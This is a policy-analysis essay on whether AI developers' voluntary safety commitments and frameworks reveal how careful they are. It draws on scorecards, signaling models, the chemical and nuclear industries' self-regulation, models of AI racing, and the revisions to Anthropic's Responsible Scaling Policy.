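Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%. The paper also reports this average as 22.9%, because it counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, as 0% in one place and 100% in another. Companies scored 35% on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

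The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. But half the companies did not make models that generate audio or images, and many of them got full marks without doing anything. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

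Vague wording made the scoring harder. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies also gave themselves more credit than the researchers did. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with other companies and governments. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws without specifying that they covered its AI systems.

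Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, while those that signed in September scored 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The gap was wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, and the other ten companies, with averages of 74.4% and 40.7%.

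Comparing Forum members with other signatories is almost the same as comparing July 2023 signatories with September ones, since all six members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. This suggests that signing early means little by itself, although one company can't settle the matter. Membership may not show much about care either, because the Forum publishes guidance that helps companies comply, and some of the commitments made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop their own models.

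### Twelve frameworks compared

Signing a government's text does not show that a company is more careful than the other signatories, but each company writes its own safety framework. The fullest comparison of the twelve frameworks is a study by Stelling and her co-authors, first published in December 2025. It comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others checked the results. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. The researchers expected low scores because they had adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades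 to develop their practices.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. No company scored above 50% in any of the four areas. Nine of the twelve had no process for discovering unforeseen kinds of risk, and the other three barely mentioned one. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

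A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score highest on governance, at 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies can borrow governance practices such as risk committees from banks and airlines. The combined framework would score only 39% on risk analysis, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

The 54% is encouraging because it shows that companies could promise much more than most of them do. But it also shows that a careless developer could copy its rivals' best clauses and have the highest-scoring framework in the industry without changing anything it does.

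No developer has set itself apart by making firmer promises, which is puzzling if such promises have no downside and readers reward them. Perhaps firm promises create legal risk or limit a developer's flexibility. Or perhaps readers check only that a framework exists, so a developer gains little from writing a better one. Both explanations seem plausible. If the first is right, differences between frameworks may indicate how careful developers are. If the second is right, the differences may reflect little more than how much effort each company put into writing.

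There are other reasons not to equate ambitious commitments with care. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Companies with less capable models may also find ambitious promises easier to make, because a company gives up nothing by promising to halt development at a dangerous level of capability it never expects to reach.

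### Full or partial pooling

In partial pooling, only some careless developers copy the careful ones, so a published commitment is evidence that a developer is careful, but not proof.

Suppose a more demanding framework costs a careless developer 35 per sale but a careful one only 5, because the careful one already does most of what the framework describes. If all three careless developers published it, the price would be 88 and each would earn only 3, less than the 10 it could earn by staying silent. If none did, publishers could charge 100, and a careless developer would earn 15 by joining them. The market settles with one careless developer publishing alongside the seven careful ones. Publishers then charge 95, and the careless one earns 95 − 50 − 35 = 10, the same as if it had stayed silent.

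*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) finds this pattern in a more general model, where people can use AI to produce work meant to show their ability. Making imitation hard enough to rule out full pooling does not necessarily produce separation. As fewer low-ability people imitate, the shared message becomes stronger evidence of ability, which makes imitation worthwhile for those who still do it.

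The White House signatures seem close to full pooling among the companies that signed. The frameworks look more like partial pooling, because some companies have published none and the published frameworks vary in quality. But this variation is informative only if it reflects how careful the developers are.

As a rough check, the table shows whether three sets of scores rank the companies in the same order: the White House scores, the scores for framework text, and the grades that the Future of Life Institute's experts gave for safety frameworks alone in the Summer 2026 index.

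| Developer | White House commitments (to end of 2024) | Framework text (2025) | Framework grade (Summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| G42 | Not scored | 24% | Not graded |
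| xAI | Not scored | 16% | D |

The rankings mostly agree. For the eight companies with both percentage scores, the rank correlation is 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. OpenAI and Anthropic rank in the top two in every column. Google DeepMind and Meta swap places, but only one percentage point separates them on framework text. Stelling and her co-authors explain that Meta described its risk scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

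The studies agree much less on the companies' scores than on their order. Anthropic scored 80% in the White House study and 34% in the SaferAI study because the first measured whether a company had shown any adequate evidence, while the second compared it with nuclear power. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored companies' policies against 42 practices recommended by the British government, and none met more than 82% of them. A score therefore means very little unless the reader knows what standard was used.

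Agreement between rankings isn't proof that they are right, because all of them reward companies that document their work well.

Scores are also close together in the middle of the field, where seven of the twelve frameworks score between 16% and 24%. On text alone, xAI is only four points behind Google DeepMind, yet in the Summer 2026 index, which drew on much more evidence, xAI received an F overall and Google DeepMind a C. This suggests that frameworks can help identify the top two companies but are a poor way to distinguish the rest.

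### What the scores leave out

A framework describes what a company promises, which may differ from what it does. xAI had committed to share the results of its safety evaluations but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. The Future of Life Institute also finds that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual practice.

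As with the index grades, silence can make a careful developer look bad. A developer that follows 90% of the recommended practices but discloses only a third of those would score 30%, while one that follows 40% and discloses them all would score 40%. This is most likely to happen with security, because describing how a company protects its weights could help a thief. However, at least one company earned each of the points for weight security, so some disclosure must be possible.

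Researchers also differ on how to treat a company that publishes nothing. In the White House study, a company scores zero on any indicator it says nothing about. The SaferAI study excludes companies without a framework, so its median covers only companies that have one. In the Summer 2026 index, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no safety framework but still got a D− in that category, largely because of the rules they face in China. DeepSeek, another Chinese company without a framework, got an F.

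Even a complete and honest framework might not be a good one. The SaferAI researchers checked whether each framework described the right processes, not whether those processes would work. A company could score well for clear thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would never reach them. The researchers also acknowledge that public rankings could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

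The scores also go out of date quickly. The White House study stops before the Paris summit, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that the SaferAI study had assessed, dropping its promise to pause development regardless of what competitors do.

### Voluntary commitments as a first step

A promise may still be useful even if it doesn't help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones. Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments are a normal stage on the way to regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before American regulators turned them into formal rules. Trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it works, and writing rules too early can backfire. His example is an American environmental law whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects.

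Commitments may also matter in court. To decide whether a company was negligent, judges often look at what similar companies do. If most developers promise to run a certain test and then run it, a court could expect the same of a developer that never promised anything. This benefit doesn't depend on telling careful developers from careless ones, and it may even be greater when everyone makes the same promise. The wording matters, though, because a court can't learn much about reasonable care from a list of things companies might do.

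Specific promises also give outsiders something to check. Critics could point to the missing Grok 4 model card because xAI had promised to share its results. *The Confidence Game* cites a result by Sobel that senders may be more honest if they deal with the same receiver repeatedly and want to build credibility. For AI developers, this incentive works best for promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a report. A careless developer could keep all of those promises and still skimp on testing that outsiders don't see.

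The main objection is that companies can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever they like. In 2018, after employees protested, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped the pledge in 2025. Wildeford also doubts that the usual path to regulation is fast enough, since aviation had decades to develop its standards. He concludes that voluntary commitments are worth supporting but that stronger measures will soon be necessary.

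Commitments could also do harm if people trust them too much. In the running example, buyers who believe every framework pay 100 for products worth 88 on average. Governments could make a similar mistake and delay stronger rules because the industry seems to be regulating itself. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

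It is hard to tell how often that happens, because a company can keep many of these promises by listing things it already did. The White House study measured what companies had disclosed, not whether the commitments changed their behavior. It proposes that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it and whether they changed anything as a result.

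## What voluntary safety programmes did in other industries

Outsiders can rarely check whether a voluntary promise changed what an AI developer does, but they can in the American chemical industry, where thousands of plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a voluntary safety code, and researchers have used the emissions reports to study which companies followed it and whether it made a difference.

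### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People mostly did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived near a plant.

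The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and every member had to adopt it. The association had about 180 members, which together produced most of the industry's output.

The code covered how companies managed safety but set no targets for results. Members promised "ongoing" reductions in waste, for example, and each company decided how large the reductions would be. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less office paper. Members also assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

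### Who joined

Members may pollute more than other companies because dirtier companies are more likely to join (adverse selection) or because companies make less effort after joining (moral hazard). To separate these effects, King and Lenox compared members with non-members in 1990, just after the programme began, and then compared how quickly the two groups improved.

Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

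King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they are, using the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency rules. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant on the difference:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and sector

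A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

Members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. They also polluted more than similar companies and worked in dirtier parts of the industry. The estimates imply that a company with an average chance of membership (8.6%) would have had a chance of about 12% if it were one standard deviation dirtier than its peers, and about 20% if its sector were one standard deviation dirtier. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company could say it had followed accepted practice, which is most useful to companies that expect accidents.

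But it isn't clear that the code attracted these companies. The association dates to 1872 and was originally meant to protect its members from harmful regulation, a protection that dirty companies have good reason to want. When the code arrived, existing members had to adopt it or leave. The companies that joined later are a better test, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join or of clean ones to leave. The newcomers were dirtier than non-members but similar to existing members. The study therefore shows that the code failed to keep weak performers out, but it is much weaker evidence that the code attracted them.

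### Pollution after joining

In the main comparison, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members'. When King and Lenox compared the same companies before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies changed status. They are therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up improvement.

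The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. This may be because the code drew critics' attention to companies outside it, or because members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

Companies may also have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, in which case they would have improved slowly even if the programme helped them. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, deals with this problem by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it would not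 directly make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner.

A study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to the others. The method assumes that companies transfer little pollution-cutting technology between their plants, although the researchers tested this statistically.

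### Accidents after joining

The same two researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

The table uses figures from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

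| Group of plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 |
| Members, predicted by the model | 1.32 |
| Members, predicted if they had not joined | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members, so the estimated 69% reduction depends on the model's prediction that, outside the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members did. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Membership seems likely to have reduced accidents, but by less than 69%.

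Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution because companies had more to gain from preventing accidents. Accidents raise a company's own liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent some of them by paying more attention. The programme required chief executives to sign safety reports and face their peers at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution, by contrast, usually requires expensive equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might gain little by emitting less.

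### The cost of a rival's accident

Careful companies also have a financial reason to care how their rivals behave. Barnett and King (*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008) studied 92 chemical accidents that injured or killed people between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each accident, compared with the movement expected from the wider market.

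Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After Responsible Care began, it was negligible. Barnett and King also tested whether the loss shrank because people were forgetting Bhopal, but the time since the disaster had no significant effect.

These losses give careful companies a reason to police careless ones. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled that Bhopal made companies realise that even the best safety record would not protect them from another company's accident.

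However, Responsible Care may have reduced the losses mainly through better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency response centre. Accidents at members' plants did less damage to the rest of the industry after the programme began, but members were no better protected than non-members from accidents elsewhere. Barnett and King did not measure communication directly, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

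If they are right, the code could have weakened the incentive that led companies to create it, because a careful company has less reason to police its rivals if their accidents no longer affect its share price. King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen. Fishermen have to protect the fish because overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, but a chemical association can protect its members by changing what the public thinks, even if pollution stays the same.

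### Expulsion and outside certification

An association can keep careless companies out by threatening to expel them, but only if expulsion leaves them worse off than never joining. Suppose membership improves a careless company's reputation by an amount worth 10, and following the code would cost it 15. If nobody checks, the company joins, ignores the code and gains 10. If the association catches and expels half of such companies before they benefit, joining is still worth 5 on average. But if expulsion is public and an expelled company loses 20 as a result, joining leaves the company 5 worse off on average, so it stays out.

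The threat of expulsion keeps out companies that don't intend to comply only if being expelled would leave them worse off than never joining. That is hard for an association to arrange, because a member can escape most punishments by leaving first. The association may also be reluctant to expel companies whose fees and support it needs.

Other American trade associations adopted codes around the same time, including those for oil in 1990, chemical distribution in 1991, textiles in 1992 and forest products in 1994, according to a list published by the National Academies. In 2003, Lenox and Nash examined adverse selection in four trade association programmes. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003), an overview, concludes that programmes without explicit penalties are likely to suffer from both adverse selection and moral hazard. Responsible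 Care's first decade fits this conclusion, but the association never expelled anyone for breaking the code, so that decade does not show whether a real threat of expulsion would have changed who joined.

Responsible Care did become stricter. According to Barnett and King, its leadership changed, partly because of articles suggesting that members had not reduced their pollution, and the new leaders reportedly disciplined some members. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent third party instead of assessing itself.

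Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether third-party certification made members of a voluntary programme safer. They compared changes in the probability and severity of accidents at members' plants with changes at other plants, using data on 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and members may already have made the easiest changes. But the result is a reason not to assume that certification will make a weak code effective, because an outside auditor can confirm that a company follows the required practices even if those practices do little to prevent accidents.

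### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO's founding chairman described each operator as a hostage of every other. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant in the United States since the accident.

King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that INPO had done a great deal to make accidents less likely. Its main advantage over Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to shut plants down. INPO could pass its assessment of an operator to the commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. INPO had done this twice when King and Lenox wrote, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission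 a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A chemical company could escape its association's penalties by giving up its membership, but an operator that left INPO would still be subject to the commission.

INPO also had fewer companies to watch. Government regulation reduced competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a cheaper rival.

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence on Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, almost every company usually joins such a programme at about the same time. This removes most of the adverse selection problem, because self-selection has little effect on who the members are. But it also leaves researchers with few non-members for comparison, so they cannot easily tell how much of any improvement came from the programme.

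### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have much in common with the early members of Responsible Care. They choose many of their own safety thresholds and mostly judge their own compliance. One developer's accident could also lead to stricter rules or lost customers for all of them, although rivals might gain some of the customers who leave that developer. If rivals would lose more than they gain, careful developers have a reason to put pressure on careless ones.

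The Frontier Model Forum, the main AI industry association, does not seem to have attracted the weakest performers. Its members scored well above other companies on the White House commitments, though those scores measured only what companies disclosed.

The small number of frontier developers makes AI more like nuclear power. A few companies can watch each other more easily than hundreds can, and each has more to gain from protecting the industry's reputation. But AI developers compete fiercely for customers and staff, so extra spending on safety could put a developer at a disadvantage that nuclear operators largely avoided. An AI version of INPO would probably need a regulator that could act on its reports.

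A small number of companies also makes it hard to measure whether a programme works. King and Lenox had about 1,500 companies to compare, while only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. Among so few, even a large difference between members and non-members could be due to chance or to one unusual company.

AI also changes much faster than chemical manufacturing. Eleven years passed between the launch of Responsible Care and the publication of King and Lenox's study, and another five before certification became mandatory. A chemical plant may use the same basic process for much of that time, but an AI developer could release many generations of models, and its care with one might be weak evidence of its care with the next.

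The biggest obstacle to a similar study of AI developers is that AI has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions register. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because the law required plants to report the same substances in the same units every year. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers could report incidents and test results, but these would be harder to compare because the danger a model poses has no common unit.

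If the difference between accidents and pollution holds for AI, voluntary programmes should work best where carelessness harms the developer itself. For example, a developer has a commercial reason to keep a promise to prevent leaks of customer data. It has less reason to spend heavily on stopping its model from helping someone attack a stranger, and a voluntary code without penalties would probably be less effective there.

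## How rivalry weakens commitments after they are published

A voluntary code without penalties works only while companies choose to follow it, and competition can lead them to stop. If they do, the problem is moral hazard, because the same developers stay in the market but take less care than they promised.

### When a promise is worth keeping

A developer that cares only about profit keeps a promise if

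*L* > *m* × *v*

Here *L* is the developer's loss from breaking the promise, such as fewer customers, staff departures or a fine. Keeping the promise would delay its next model by *m* months, and each month is worth *v* in sales and position against rivals.

Suppose that breaking a promise would cost a developer $3 billion and keeping it would mean a three-month delay. If each month of delay costs $500 million, the total is $1.5 billion and the developer keeps its promise. If a boom raises the monthly cost to $1.2 billion, the total is $3.6 billion and the developer breaks its promise, even though it cares about safety as much as before.

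The loss from breaking a promise can also grow in a boom, because a larger company has more customers to lose. If the gain and the loss both double, the company's decision stays the same. But fines often have a fixed limit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that California's law on frontier AI set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation when Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Delaying a model would not stop all of a company's sales, but a fine of this size hardly affects the decision to keep or break a promise.

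A careful developer also counts the harm it might cause, so it has more to lose by breaking its word. Suppose the loss is $3 billion for a careful developer and $2 billion for a careless one. If keeping the promise costs $500 million a month, both keep it. At $800 million a month only the careful one does, and at $1.2 billion neither does. Outsiders therefore learn most from broken promises when the pressure is moderate, because under extreme pressure both kinds of developer break them.

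How much a developer loses by delaying a month depends largely on what rivals do. Suppose that $960 million of the $1.2 billion comes from losing ground to them and $240 million from selling the product later. If every developer paused for the same three months, each would lose only $720 million, and even the careless ones would keep the promise.

### Models of racing and restraint

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the original model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 journal article. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. More teams, and more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. So can information about rivals' progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

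Each team in that model chooses its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company passes the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

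When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is for both companies to race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable but pacing is. Under pacing, a company that is behind races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, so the companies could race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do.

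Starting level with each other at the safety threshold, both companies do at least as well by pacing as by racing if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Here *λ* is the effective rate of disaster while the companies race, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of their top speed. A company's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capabilities advance and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's do. Suppose that at top speed *α* is 30% a year and *β* is 20%, and that safety advances at half that speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points to each company's annual profit growth, so pacing is better for both if the risk of disaster is above 5% a year. But a company that races while its rival paces gains more than 5 points, so racing can persist even when both would prefer to pace. A boom that widens the gap between *α* and *β* raises the level of risk above which pacing is better for both.

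Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a company's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In Armstrong's earlier model, by contrast, information increases risk. The results differ because Armstrong's teams cannot respond to what they learn, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can. The newer model is probably closer to real AI developers, which release new systems several times a year and watch one another closely. But it has only two companies, and it assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever they do.

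Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much rivalry speeds up developers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule set to maximise their joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1%.

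These numbers are illustrative calibrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of competition that would make developers in the model race at that speed. No strength of competition produces the assumed speed if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.

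The model does produce the 69 months, but only under a rule that nearly halts work on making AI models more capable. In the race, each developer spends half its computing power on that work. Halving that share would delay the end of the period only from 18 months to about 22. By Gan's formula, reaching 69 months requires cutting the share to less than 0.1%.

In Gan's model, developers race because they want the prize for finishing first and because each bears only a third of the danger that its speed creates. Competition for the prize accounts for an estimated 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

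If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down only partway, so risk falls by less than it would if all three followed the rule. Gan warns that under a different prize structure, rivals might not slow down at all. Safety audits without a limit on speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, would not slow the race.

Voluntary promises do better in a model where breaking them can be punished. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let developers choose whether to commit to safe development. Other developers or an outside institution can then slow down anyone who commits and cheats, but they do not punish those who never committed.

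In one version of the model, taking shortcuts makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If its chance of losing everything as a result is between 33% and 78%, developers tend to take shortcuts even though they would be better off as a group if they stayed safe. Commitments backed by sanctions largely solve this problem, and they don't discourage risk-taking when the danger is lower. The model includes only the losses of developers who take the risk, so it probably makes shortcuts look better for society than they are. The sanctions also require someone who can catch developers who break their commitments and slow them down, and AI developers have no such power over each other.

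### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies to test how people behave in a simple race. In each round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

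The participant who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

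The clearest pattern was in how participants responded to their opponents. Among participants who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (*p* = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

Falling behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

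The rules of the game may also explain part of the effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) explains that only a winner or a tied player could lose everything. Someone who expected to lose the race could therefore choose Unsafe at little risk, whereas a real developer that is behind can still cause a disaster and face the consequences. The experiment is better evidence that people answer a rival's shortcuts with their own than it is for the claim in the paper's title. It also cannot show how company executives would behave, or how anyone would behave if the harm fell on outsiders.

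### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer changing its commitments. Anthropic (2026) publishes every version and explains the changes. The latest version as of early October 2026 was 3.4.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three; less specific safeguards; more internal checks |
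| 2.1 | March 2025 | New danger thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard, which excludes theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more unilateral pledge to pause; new risk reports and safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for an oversight trust to approve outside reviewers |
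| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated research; fully unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; disclosure of redactions |

Some of these changes tightened the policy and others loosened it, but version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the old commitments into plans that the company will follow regardless of its rivals and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The plans include a promise to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's analysis,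 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, points out that Anthropic had earlier presented some of the industry recommendations as unilateral commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It will also make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no harder to implement, but it doesn't promise to delay development to do so.

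The first of these promises resembles the leader's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But both promises depend on facts about competitors, and Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Neither promise covers the case where a careful developer is level with a careless one, which seems quite likely in a boom.

Two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence. The old commitments were therefore closer to constraining Anthropic when it replaced them. Version 3.0 did add some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the report justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, Anthropic's board and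 the oversight trust must approve it.

### The reasons for the change and the replies

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

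Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the officer responsible for the policy, said in an interview for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic had hoped its commitments would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but that this had not happened. He also argued that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others went ahead, it would have no real credibility to talk about the risks.

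The models and the experiment support part of this argument. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but it does lead the other developers to slow down a little. Participants in the experiment were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. So a pause by Anthropic might influence its rivals somewhat, though neither study includes the safety research and political influence that Anthropic says it would lose.

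Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and works at Anthropic, gives a different reason. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old policy created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He doesn't believe that this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But in the earlier example, a test result that puts a model just below the threshold saves the developer $3.6 billion, and outsiders can rarely check the result. Dropping the pause could therefore make a developer more honest about what its models can do.

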